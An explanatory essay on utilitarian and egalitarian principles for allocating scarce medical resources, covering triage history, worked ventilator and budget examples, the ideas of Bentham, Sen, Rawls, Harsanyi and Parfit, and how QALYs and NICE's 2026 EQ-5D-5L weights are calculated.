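# Utilitarian and egalitarian values in allocating scarce medical resources

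## Why medical care is rationed and which rules compete

Medical care is scarce whenever a health system cannot give every patient everything that would help, and rationing is deciding who goes without. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* cites a definition from a task force of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, under which rationing "necessarily means that beneficial interventions are withheld from some individuals". Much rationing is routine. Mitchell Levy, who led the task force, included how doctors divide their time among patients and their decisions not to order tests that will probably not help.

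In *Rationing of Health Care*, Lamm traced the problem to unlimited needs, or at least perceived needs, and limited resources. Jonsen and Edwards are less fatalistic in *Resource Allocation*. They argue that better efficiency or more investment can often relieve a shortage, and that rationing becomes necessary only where those remedies fail.

People disagree about how to ration medical care. Some rules aim at the greatest total benefit, which requires aggregation, or adding up benefits and losses across different people. These rules owe much to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Egalitarian rules aim at equal treatment, equal chances or more equal outcomes, even if that reduces the total benefit. Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Anyone who defends one of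 these positions has to say when it is right to leave some people worse off so that others gain more.

### Scarce things and scarce money

A hospital with one donor kidney for two patients is short of organs, while a health service with a fixed budget is short of money. The two shortages differ somewhat morally. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, point out that nobody can divert a heart or a dose of influenza vaccine to a purpose outside health, and that denying a heart to one person makes it available to another. Money can be spent elsewhere, so if a health service declines to buy an expensive drug, the money may go to nurses or to a road. If it buys the drug, other patients lose the health that the money would have bought for them. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost, and usually no one can name the patients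 who bear it.

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, distinguish between causes of scarcity. Nature limits the supply of organs, manufacture and distribution limit the supply of vaccines, and money limits access to the costly drugs for rare diseases that are their subject. Huesch (2012), in *One and done*, describes donor organs as absolutely scarce, in contrast to goods that are only relatively scarce. This distinction depends partly on policy, however. Jonsen and Edwards note that even the organ shortage results from a social preference for voluntary donation over routine removal or a commercial market. Ventilators and intensive-care beds are hard to classify because a government can buy more of them over a year, but a doctor treating patients tonight can use only those already in the hospital.

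Where an allocation rule applies may depend on the kind of scarcity. Persad and colleagues developed their proposal for life-saving interventions that are persistently scarce. They thought it was too early to apply the proposal to health care as a whole, and that reducing waste and increasing spending should come first there.

Many scarce goods, such as ventilators, are also indivisible. A budget can be divided, but spreading it thinly over every patient may buy none of the expected benefit because, as Bond and colleagues observe, a drug works only at some minimum dose. Persad and colleagues argue that for indivisible goods, benefiting people equally requires giving them equal chances, because equal amounts are impossible.

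### Known patients and whole programmes

A doctor with one free bed chooses between known patients, while a minister who must fund either a screening programme or a new cancer drug chooses between groups whose members nobody can yet identify. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, call the doctor's decision microallocation and the minister's macroallocation. A related distinction is between identified lives, meaning individuals known to be in danger, and statistical lives, meaning the unknown people whom a policy will save or lose.

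Tilburt and Sulmasy (2017), in *Context and scale*, treat scale and urgency as separate dimensions, although the two are easy to confuse. Both are matters of degree, and the paper's examples cover every combination of small or large scale with low or high urgency.

| | Everyday allocation of general resources | Acute shortage of one specific good |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions for large groups | The budget of the US National Institutes of Health | Stocks of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin after an anthrax attack |
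| Decisions about individuals | Whether to order a CT scan for a headache | Intensive-care beds on a very busy night |

This distinction helps show where doctors have long disagreed. According to Tilburt and Sulmasy, all sides accept that doctors may have to ration intensive-care beds in a disaster, but they disagree about rationing CT scans. Some hold that doctors cannot avoid limiting care and should therefore do it fairly and consider cost. Others reply that a doctor's primary obligation is to the individual patient, and that setting limits for society's sake is someone else's job.

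*Rationing is a reality in rural physiotherapy* adds a middle level, the region or hospital, and finds that decisions at higher levels often narrow the options at lower ones. A doctor who has to choose between two patients for one ventilator is constrained by an earlier decision about how many ventilators to buy.

### Triage

Triage is the sorting of patients to decide who is treated first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally applied to agricultural products. Iserson and Moskop reserve the term for cases that meet three conditions: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient individually, and that worker follows an established plan, which excludes improvised favouritism.

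Triage grew out of war. In his memoir of the 1812 Russian campaign, Dominique-Jean Larrey, surgeon to Napoleon's Imperial Guard, wrote that the dangerously wounded must be treated first, "without regard to rank or distinction", while those with lesser injuries wait. Strządała (2026), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey i geneza triage’u*, read all four volumes of his memoirs and found the practice throughout, though Larrey never used "triage" as a technical term. She adds that some historians credit the idea to his contemporary Pierre-François Percy.

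Later surgeons changed Larrey's rule. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed concentrating on patients who needed immediate treatment and would probably benefit from it, and deferring those who were slightly hurt or would probably die anyway. A surgical manual of 1917 went further, invoking "the greatest good of the greatest number" and saying that one urgent case might have to wait if it would take the time in which surgeons could treat a dozen others. Unlike Larrey's rule, which put the soldiers in most danger first, the 1917 rule could let a soldier surgeons could have saved die because treating him would take too long.

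The good that a rationing rule promotes can be something other than health. When the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, American military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of those with infected wounds, because the soldiers with gonorrhoea could return to duty.

Baker and Strosberg (1992), in *Triage and Equality*, distinguish an egalitarian model of triage from a utilitarian one. They conclude that the egalitarian model is widespread on battlefields, in emergency rooms and in intensive care, while the utilitarian model has appeared only sporadically, although many commentators have assumed that triage is utilitarian. *Triage in a Pandemic* also treats the two models as distinct and criticizes how regularly people confuse them. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because Larrey's rule of treating the most urgent wounds first can also be defended as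 efficient. Iserson and Moskop note that it seems to use resources better than treating patients at random or in order of arrival. In an ordinary emergency department, everyone is treated eventually, so putting the sickest first makes other patients wait longer. The two models lead to different choices when patients who wait will die.

### The competing rules

Six rules recur in the literature. The first three listed here are maximising rules: they give care where it produces the most of something.

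- Most lives. Save as many people as possible, however long each of them then lives.
- Most life-years. Add up the years that the survivors gain, so that 40 years for one person count the same as ten years for each of four.
- Most QALYs. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health counted at a lower weight. The quality weight runs from 1 for full health to 0 for being dead, and health economists derive it from surveys.
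- Equal chances. Hold a lottery in which every candidate has the same probability of winning.
- First come, first served. Treat people in order of arrival.
- Priority to the worse off. Give a benefit of a given size more weight the worse off its recipient. "Worse off" may mean sickest at the moment, or it may mean having had the least life so far.

Persad and colleagues add social usefulness, either future (priority for workers who produce vaccine in a pandemic) or past (priority for former organ donors). They reject first come, first served and sickest first outright, and consider most of the other principles relevant but insufficient alone. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute these judgments.

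Persad and colleagues apply the label "utilitarian" to saving the most lives and the most life-years. But Cookson and Dolan, in *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, argue that maximising a population's health differs from classical utilitarianism, which values happiness. The difference can change a decision, because someone who maximises well-being must count the anguish of a patient's parents for its own sake, while someone who maximises health counts it only if it makes the parents ill.

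The other is "need", which can mean an immediate threat to life, present suffering, ill health over a whole lifetime, or the capacity to benefit from treatment. Cookson and Dolan show that these definitions rank the same patients differently. Doctors often say that care should follow clinical need alone, but this is not a neutral alternative to the rules above, because it depends on which definition is used. Cookson and Dolan say that if need is left undefined, the principle amounts only to the claim that any rationing decision is right so long as a clinician made it.

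### Three senses of equality

Defenders of nearly every rule say that it treats people equally, and they can all be sincere because "equally" has several meanings. One is equal consideration, which means that each person's interests carry the same weight in the decision. A maximising rule can meet this standard and still deny a patient treatment. Iserson and Moskop explain that the principle of utility forbids ignoring anyone's interests but does not require similar consequences for everyone.

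Equal chances is a stronger demand because it requires every candidate to have the same probability of getting the treatment. Bond and colleagues derive it from equal consideration. They argue that if a health service cannot give everyone the same therapy, and no relevant reason favours one candidate over another, fairness requires an equal chance for each. The argument depends largely on the second condition, and the hard dispute is about what to do when candidates differ in relevant ways. Persad and colleagues think it inappropriate to choose at random between a patient who can gain 40 years and one who can gain four months.

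Equality of outcomes means that people end up with, for instance, similarly long and healthy lives. This can require unequal chances today, since narrowing the gap means favouring whoever has had least. Applied strictly, the principle could even favour leaving a treatment unused, because that can also keep people equal. Cookson and Dolan report that most writers who advocate egalitarian principles would combine equality with other aims, such as maximising health.

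### The three-patient example

Suppose a hospital has one available ventilator and three patients who will each die without it. Ana is 25. With the ventilator, she has a 0.5 chance of survival and would gain 50 years if she survived. Ben is 70, with a 0.9 chance of survival and 10 years to gain. Cleo is 45, with a 0.8 chance of survival and 32 years to gain. She would live those years in poorer health, so they have a quality weight of 0.6, while Ana's and Ben's years have a weight of 1.

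Expected life-years are the chance of survival multiplied by the years gained. Expected QALYs are expected life-years multiplied by the quality weight. For Cleo, this gives 0.8 × 32 = 25.6 life-years and 25.6 × 0.6 = 15.4 QALYs. The lottery column is the average of the other three because each patient has a one-in-three chance of winning.

| Expected result if the ventilator goes to | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Winner of an equal lottery |
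|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Life-years gained | 25 | 9 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| QALYs gained | 25 | 9 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

The hospital would treat Ben to save the most lives, Cleo to gain the most life-years, and Ana to gain the most QALYs. Three people who agree that the hospital should do as much good as possible can therefore each give the ventilator to a different patient.

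Ana also comes first if priority goes to the youngest patient, but because of her age rather than her expected benefit. If her chance of survival fell to 0.2, her expected gain would drop to 10 QALYs and Cleo would come first under the QALY rule, while Ana would still come first under a strict youngest-first rule. Treating the sickest first, meaning those with the worst prospects without treatment, cannot rank the three patients because all of them would die untreated. Under first come, first served, the patient who reached the hospital earliest would be treated.

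Equalising outcomes, measured by length of life, also favours saving Ana. Without the ventilator, the three patients die at 25, 45 and 70, a gap of 45 years between the longest and the shortest life. If Ana survives to 75, the gap shrinks to 30 years. Saving Ben instead widens it from 45 years to 55, and saving Cleo widens it to 52.

In this case, the maximising rules conflict with each other as much as with the egalitarian ones, so the dispute is not only between total benefit and equality. The lottery saves more lives on average than the QALY rule (0.73 against 0.5) and gains more than twice as many life-years as the most-lives rule (19.9 against 9). Whether choosing equality reduces total benefit therefore depends on how benefit is measured.

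Some of these results also depend on very small differences in the estimates. Cleo's lead over Ana is 0.6 life-years, and it disappears if Ana's chance of survival is 0.512 instead of 0.5, a difference no doctor could detect at the bedside. Ben's lead over Ana in lives saved is much more robust.

Published cases show the same divisions. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could each live only another ten. Counting lives favours saving the three, whereas counting life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 years to 30. Cookson and Dolan imagine £4,000 that can treat only one of four patients: Daniel, a child in urgent need of a life-saving experimental drug; Steve, hurt in a car accident; Marinder, an elderly woman with a bad hip; and Joanne, newly diagnosed with HIV. Prioritising immediate threats to life favours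 Daniel, as does equalising lifetime health. Maximising health favours Steve, but this depends on the estimated benefit of Daniel's drug, and if the drug would give Daniel a full life, this rule favours him too.

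## What Bentham's greatest-happiness principle says about equality

The English jurist and reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave utilitarianism its first systematic form. He wrote mainly for lawmakers, who must weigh the interests of people they will never meet. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he wrote that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is "the measure of right and wrong". According to Burns's *Happiness and Utility*, Bentham most likely took the phrase from an English translation of the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria.

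The phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is ambiguous, because the choice that produces the most happiness may not be the one that makes the most people happy. Bentham left it out of his best-known book, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). There he judges every action by its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those whose interests are in question. He calls the community a "fictitious body" and defines its interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". He uses "happiness" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain.

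### Measuring and adding up

Adding up pleasures and pains requires measuring them, and Bentham lists seven dimensions for doing so. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Someone judging an action must also ask whether the feeling will lead to more of the same kind (fecundity) and whether it will stay free of feelings of the opposite kind (purity). The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people affected.

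A hip replacement illustrates Bentham's dimensions of pleasure and pain. The pain of the operation is intense, close and nearly certain, but short. The relief is less certain and comes later, but it may last fifteen years. The relief is fecund because a patient who can walk again can enjoy many other things, and somewhat impure because rehabilitation hurts. Extent is the number of people affected, which includes the patient's husband, who no longer has to help her up the stairs.

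Bentham's procedure adds up one person's pleasures and subtracts their pains, then does the same for everyone else affected. Finally, it weighs the total for those who gain against the total for those who lose. He did not expect anyone to follow this procedure before every decision, but offered it as an ideal to approach. The expected QALYs of Ana, Ben and Cleo similarly combine something like certainty, duration and intensity, although they measure health rather than pleasure.

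The last step is the most contestable. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, notes that Bentham himself compared adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears. Bentham still assumed it could be done, though he called the assumption a "fictitious postulatum".

### Why Bentham dropped "the greatest number"

In later life, when he had become a radical democrat, Bentham returned to the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" as a slogan against rulers who governed for their own benefit. In 1822 he explained that "the greatest happiness of all" would not do because one person's happiness can always compete with another's, and when it does, a government has to settle for the happiness of the greatest number.

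By 1829 Bentham had changed his mind about the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill* (Rosen, 2003) reproduces his example. A community has 4,001 members with equal shares of happiness, and someone takes the shares of 2,000 of them and divides these among the other 2,001. The phrase seems to recommend this, since the greater number gains. Bentham answered that total happiness would fall, because a person can experience more unhappiness than happiness in any given time. In a second version, the 4,001 begin equal in liberty, power and wealth, and the majority enslaves the other 2,000. Bentham thought it obvious that this would not raise the happiness of the whole. "The question answers itself," he wrote. Burns reports that he also used real minorities as examples, namely the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland.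 From then on he preferred to speak of the greatest happiness principle.

Bentham's reason for protecting the minority is that oppression lowers total happiness. This reason is much stronger for a large minority than for a small one. Suppose, with numbers he did not supply, that everyone starts at 10 and that slavery puts each of the 2,000 people in the minority at −20. Each member of the majority would have to rise from 10 to about 40 to keep the total the same, which is hardly credible. But if the majority enslaves only one person, that person loses 30, and a gain of 0.0075 for each of the other 4,000 makes up for it.

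Bentham also argued against sacrificing one person to benefit others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) quotes him as saying that whoever sacrifices one person's fortune to increase that of others will have the same reason to sacrifice a second, a third and a hundredth, so that "the interest of everybody is sacred, or the interest of nobody". Rosen builds on this, arguing that people need security above all and that no one is secure in a society that sacrifices anybody. This is a strong argument against sacrifices that people know about and fear. But because it depends on consequences, it is weaker when the losers are few and nobody else expects to become one.

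### Everybody to count for one

The best-known statement of utilitarian equality is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which John Stuart Mill called "Bentham's dictum" in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, could not confirm that Bentham used those words but found a version of the idea. Guidi (2008), in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, also treats the dictum as one that Mill attributed to Bentham, and traces the principle of equal consideration from Bentham and Mill to the economist Arthur Pigou.

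Mill thought that counting everyone's happiness equally was part of what utility means. He wrote that equal amounts of happiness are "equally desirable, whether felt by the same or ...". A duke's toothache therefore matters no more than his gardener's equally bad toothache. In 1861 this principle ruled out much ordinary prejudice, and in a hospital it still rules out favoring rich or well-connected patients.

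The dictum, like equal consideration in general, does not guarantee anyone a share. *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009) describes this as the usual reading. In a passage that Rosen quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that equal counting is "only a weighting principle" and can produce grossly unequal results.

Rosen thinks Hart misread Bentham. He points out that Bentham coined the word "maximise" and argues that Bentham used it to mean extending happiness to as many people as possible, in shares as nearly equal as circumstances allow. Some of Bentham's later writings on law support this reading. Bentham's 1789 procedure is harder to reconcile with it, because it ends in a single balance where one person's large gain can outweigh small losses to several others.

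### The falling value of extra goods

The theory also provides a second, more practical reason for equality. Bentham observed that each additional portion of wealth adds less to its owner's happiness than the one before, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. Moving a coin from a rich person to a poor one therefore normally raises total happiness.

Suppose two people share 100 units of income, and each person's well-being is the square root of their income. An equal split gives a total well-being of 14.1, while a split of 90 to 10 gives only 12.6. One can therefore prefer the equal split without valuing equality for its own sake. The same reasoning favours spreading physiotherapy sessions among patients if the first few sessions help most, but it does not apply to an indivisible good such as a ventilator.

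Bentham put limits on redistribution. He ranked the aims of civil law in the order security, subsistence, abundance and equality. Where security and equality conflict, he wrote in a passage quoted by Ben-David, "equality should give way". He thought that taking property from some people alarms everyone who owns anything, and that losing a thing usually hurts more than gaining it pleases. He expected inequality to shrink gradually as trade and industry made a country richer.

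### Equality as a tie-breaker

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and classical utilitarian, saw that the greatest-happiness principle provides no basis for choosing between two distributions with the same total happiness and the same number of people. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he proposed choosing the more equal one, arguing that only treating people differently needs special justification.

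If one policy gives two patients 10 units of well-being each and another gives them 15 and 5, Sidgwick's rule selects the first. If the second policy gives them 15 and 6, its total is one unit larger and the rule no longer applies. Equality therefore affects the choice only when the totals are exactly equal, which seldom happens. If Ana and Cleo tied exactly in expected life-years, a concern for more equal life spans could justify treating Ana, but if Cleo were even slightly ahead, the hospital would have to treat her.

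Sidgwick did not regard this as a defect. In a passage that Ben-David quotes, he replies to critics who thought Bentham's dictum required people to distribute their help equally. He says that the dictum only makes the aim precise, and that utilitarianism will prescribe unequal help if that produces more general happiness.

### When equal counting gives the disabled person less

Binmore observes that Bentham believed maximising total happiness would lead to equal shares in far more cases than modern economists accept. Equal shares do maximise the total when two people are identical and each gains less from extra money the more they already have. But people differ, and the economist Amartya Sen showed in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) how much the result depends on treating them as identical.

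In Sen's case, one of two people has a disability and gets half as much well-being as the other from any given income. With the square-root formula used above, the disabled person's well-being is half the square root of her income. Three ways of dividing 100 units give these results:

| Aim of the division | Income: disabled person / other | Well-being: disabled person / other | Total well-being |
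|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 20 / 80 | 2.24 / 8.94 | 11.18 |
| Equal incomes | 50 / 50 | 3.54 / 7.07 | 10.61 |
| Equal well-being | 80 / 20 | 4.47 / 4.47 | 8.94 |

At equal incomes, one more unit of income adds twice as much to the well-being of the person without the disability, so a rule that maximises total well-being moves money to him. It stops only when the last unit adds the same for both, which happens when the disabled person has 20 and he has 80. She is then worse off both because she gets less well-being from any given income and because she receives less income. Her well-being falls from half of his to a quarter. Sen concluded that this is the wrong way round, and that someone who is worse off at every level of income should receive more income than the other person.

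The calculation counts both people equally, since a unit of her well-being weighs exactly as much as a unit of his. But the result depends on how the disability affects her. If she needs the first 20 units of resources for a wheelchair and is otherwise like the other person, the greatest total comes from giving her 60 units and him 40. Utilitarianism can thus favour disabled people strongly or treat them harshly, depending on how much each additional unit of resources improves their well-being.

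Bentham had noticed both possibilities. Health and "bodily imperfection" are near the top of his list of 32 circumstances that affect how strongly people feel, and he says that a sick person responds less to causes of pleasure and more to causes of pain. On that view, relieving sick people's suffering is an efficient use of resources, but giving them luxuries is not. The harsher possibility appears in the three-patient example, where Cleo does not get the ventilator under the QALY rule because her health is poorer.

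### Rawls and the separateness of persons

Sen's case raises the question of why one person's large gain should make up for another's loss at all. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians answer it by treating a society as if it were one person.

1. A single person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A patient agrees to a painful operation because she will be the one who walks without pain.
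2. Utilitarianism extends this principle to society. It imagines an impartial spectator who takes on everyone's desires as if they were his own and then looks for the greatest balance of satisfaction.
3. A society contains many people with separate lives. When one of them loses and another gains, the gain does not compensate the person who lost.
4. A principle that is right for one person's choices is therefore not automatically right for society's. By moving straight from one to the other, utilitarianism fails, in Rawls's phrase, to "take seriously the distinction between persons".

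Mill's remark that happiness counts the same "whether felt by the same or by different persons" contains exactly the move that Rawls rejects.

A utilitarian can challenge the second step. Bentham began with separate individuals, gave each the same weight and added up their happiness, rather than reasoning from one person's prudence to society's. Someone who reaches the principle this way has not mistaken a society for a person, so Rawls's account of how people become utilitarians does not apply to them.

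This reply does not refute the third step. If the hospital treats Ana, her fifty years do not benefit Ben. But the untreated patient goes uncompensated whichever patient the hospital chooses, even if it chooses by lottery, so the lack of compensation is not enough to show that a decision is wrong. It does mean that whoever leaves a patient to die owes that patient a justification, and that the size of the total benefit may not be a sufficient one.

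### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification that everyone who loses out might accept. In papers of 1953 and 1955, he asked what society a rational person would choose without knowing which position in it they would occupy. Rawls later made a similar device famous as the "veil of ignorance", and Binmore notes that they arrived at it independently.

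Harsanyi's key premise is that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. With *n* people whose levels of well-being are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected well-being is the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, a rational chooser picks the society with the highest average. If the number of people is fixed, that society also has the highest total, so a self-interested chooser behind the veil makes the utilitarian choice.

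Suppose one health policy leaves each of ten people at a level of 6, while another leaves nine at 8 and one at 1. Harsanyi's chooser takes the second policy because its average is higher (7.3 rather than 6), and accepts a one-in-ten risk of being the person at 1. Rawls's chooser takes the first, because Rawls held that people behind the veil should not rely on probabilities for which they have no basis, and should make the worst position as good as possible.

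Binmore thinks Rawls's rule makes sense only in two-player contests where one player gains exactly what the other loses, and that Harsanyi is right wherever an outside authority can enforce the agreement. Without such an authority, he argues, the people who do badly once the veil of ignorance lifts will demand a new bargain, and only an agreement that gives everyone equal gains will last. A hospital can enforce its admission rules, so by this reasoning Harsanyi's view applies to it.

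The equal-probability premise can also be doubted because it does not describe a real risk, since nobody has ever faced a one-in-ten chance of being somebody else. Its best defence is that it expresses impartiality, because a chooser who assumed a better-than-equal chance of being healthy would favour the healthy. But this defence puts equal counting into the premises, so a critic who thinks impartiality requires more than equal counting still has no reason to change her mind.

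Harsanyi measured the well-being that the chooser averages by people's willingness to take risks. If a patient is indifferent between her present condition and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best possible outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, her condition scores 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. This shows how she ranks her own prospects, but not whether her 75 is worth as much as another patient's. Binmore concludes that neither of Harsanyi's arguments explains how people could agree on such comparisons. Sen went further and denied that a theory built on utility in this sense is utilitarian.

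The veil of ignorance also doesn't fully answer Rawls's objection. The imaginary chooser gambles with her own future, and her chance of a good outcome makes the risk worth taking. The real person who ends up at 1 never had that chance and never agreed to the gamble.

### Parfit on personal identity

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, challenged the assumption behind the objection. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked what makes someone the same person at 25 and at 70. He answered that it is only physical and psychological links, such as memory, intention and character, and that there is no soul or other deep fact behind them. These links come in degrees, and many of them fade over a long life.

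If that is right, the difference between one life and another is less deep than Rawls's objection supposes. A person's old age is in some ways like another person's life, yet almost everyone thinks it sensible to accept burdens now for the sake of old age. Parfit argued that it then becomes more plausible to care more about how much people suffer and less about who suffers, which is roughly the utilitarian position.

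The same premises can support the opposite conclusion. If a man at 70 is partly a different person from the one he was at 25, then imposing hardship on the young man for the old one's benefit may be unfair, and principles of fair distribution would apply within lives as well as between them. Parfit accepted that these principles might apply more widely, but argued that they would carry less weight. His account of identity cannot determine how much less. Ana at 25 may have only weak links with the woman she would be at 70, but she has none with Cleo, so even on Parfit's view Cleo's survival would not compensate Ana for dying.

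## Maximising health: quality-adjusted life years and the Oregon list

Bentham wanted lawmakers to add up pleasures and pains but had no unit to count them in. In the 1970s health economists devised a unit for health, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Alan Williams of the University of York did most to develop it in Britain, and in 1985 he drew a maximising rule from it. Lockwood (1988) reports in *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation* that Williams gave treatments high priority if their cost per QALY was low, and low priority if it was high. In 1990 Oregon ranked most of medicine in this way, but it soon abandoned the method.

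### How economists calculate a QALY

An economist needs a description of patients' health with and without a treatment to count the QALYs it adds. In Britain this usually comes from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers to each question. The EQ-5D-5L, released in 2009, offers five, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Researchers write each state as five digits, so 21111 means slight problems with walking and no others.

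The quality weights come from interviews with members of the public, using a method called time trade-off. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes the standard interview, in which people choose between ten years in some state of health and a shorter life in full health. For example, a woman might prefer ten years with constant moderate pain and difficulty walking to five healthy years, but prefer nine healthy years to those ten. The interviewer keeps changing the number of healthy years until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven, ten years in that state are worth seven healthy years to her, so its quality weight is 7/10, or 0.7. Cleo's weight of 0.6 means that people would give up four years in ten to avoid her state of health.

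Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. The interviewer asks them to compare ten healthy years followed by the ten bad ones with a number of healthy years alone. Someone who finds six healthy years equally good has in effect given up four of the ten good years to avoid the bad ones, so the state's weight is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) tried this combined method on 121 people in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*. State 21111 averaged 0.946, and 53555, which is close to the worst possible, averaged −0.104.

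The EQ-5D-5L describes 3,125 health states, too many for anyone to value in one sitting. For the current British weights, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports 1,200 interviews covering 102 states. Each person valued ten, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, and a statistical model estimated weights for the remaining states. Economists call the complete list of weights a value set.

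The last step is to multiply each weight by the years spent in that state and add up the results. If a woman with a bad hip would live 15 years at a weight of 0.5, she has 7.5 QALYs ahead of her. If an operation raises the weight to 0.8, she has 12, a gain of 4.5. A drug that gives another patient two more years at 0.5 gains one QALY.

The weights are averages, and the same condition affects people differently. Lockwood remarks that immobility is probably harder on an athlete than on a philosopher. He also doubts that most people could name an exact figure. They might say that a year of normal life is worth at least eighteen months paralysed from the waist down but not three years, which puts the weight somewhere between 0.33 and 0.67. He answers that a health service mostly needs to know which treatment does more good for the money, and that the ranking often stays the same wherever in the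 range the true weight lies. This is convincing when two treatments differ widely in the good they do for the money, but much less so when they are close.

### Getting the most health from a budget

Economists compare a new treatment with whatever patients would otherwise receive. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

(cost of new treatment − cost of old treatment) / (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with old treatment)

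If the old drug costs £10,000 and gives patients five QALYs, and the new one costs £30,000 and gives them six, the ratio is £20,000 per extra QALY. Dividing the new drug's total cost by its total benefit gives £5,000 per QALY, which is misleading because patients would have had five of the six QALYs from the old drug.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a health service has £1 million and is considering four treatments. One is for leukaemia patients, who will die soon without it.

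| Treatment | Patients | Cost per patient | QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY | Cost of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaler | 100 | £1,000 | 1 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| Cataract operation | 50 | £6,000 | 2 | £3,000 | £300,000 |
| Migraine drug | 60 | £10,000 | 1 | £10,000 | £600,000 |
| Leukaemia drug | 20 | £50,000 | 4 | £12,500 | £1,000,000 |

If the service starts at the top and works down until the money runs out, it buys the first three treatments and gains 260 QALYs. Spending everything on the leukaemia drug, which gives each patient the largest benefit, would gain 80. Buying the inhalers and the cataract operations and spending the remaining £600,000 on leukaemia would treat 12 leukaemia patients and gain 248 QALYs in all, 12 fewer than the first plan.

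This is because moving £50,000 from migraine to leukaemia takes one QALY from each of five people and gives four to one person. Any plan that pays for a more expensive QALY while a cheaper one is still available would produce more health if the money went to the cheaper one. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, quotes the health economists Weinstein and Stason making the same point, that ranking by cost per unit of benefit guarantees the most health the budget allows.

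The guarantee holds only if the service can buy treatments in small amounts. Suppose it has £100 and must fund each programme completely or not at all. One programme costs £60 and gains 66 QALYs, while two others cost £50 and gain 50 QALYs each. The first gains the most QALYs per pound, but funding it leaves £40, which is too little for either of the others. Funding those two instead would gain 100 QALYs.

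No health service can list everything it might buy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, instead judges each new treatment against its cost-effectiveness threshold, now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

Williams's figures from 1985 show how far the ranking can differ from ordinary medical priorities. He estimated the cost per QALY at £700 for a pacemaker, £750 for a hip replacement, £5,000 for a heart transplant and £14,000 for kidney dialysis in hospital. One QALY from hospital dialysis cost as much as nearly 19 from hip replacements. At the time, patients waited about three years for a new hip. Lockwood pointed out that a strict maximiser might clear the hip waiting lists first, even if that left no money for long-term dialysis and the kidney patients died.

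### Who gains and loses from the 2026 weights

The weights determine the ratio, so changing them changes which patients get treatment. Until 2026 NICE used a value set from interviews in the early 1990s and converted answers from the newer questionnaire to fit it. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) argued that public preferences had probably changed since those interviews and that survey methods had improved. NICE consulted on the new value set in the spring and adopted it in August for evaluations that begin after NICE updates its manuals.

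*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) compared the two sets. The average weight across all possible states rose from 0.14 to 0.32. The old set subtracted an extra 0.269 whenever a patient had extreme problems in any area, which lowered the weights of 211 of its 243 states. In the models NICE had used, almost every weight rose, and the lowest rose most, so the gap in weight between bad and good health narrowed.

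Invented weights show what this does to two kinds of drug:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poor health | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Better health | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| QALYs from ten years in better instead of poor health | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| QALYs from two extra years of life in poor health | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated a small sample of 39 NICE decisions from 2016 to 2024. In all 17 cancer decisions, the recalculation increased the drug's QALY gain, and the cost per QALY fell by 11 per cent on average. In all 11 decisions on drugs that relieve other illnesses without prolonging life, the gain shrank, and the cost per QALY rose by 61 per cent on average. Results were mixed for drugs that prolong life in illnesses other than cancer, with the cost per QALY falling in seven of 11 decisions.

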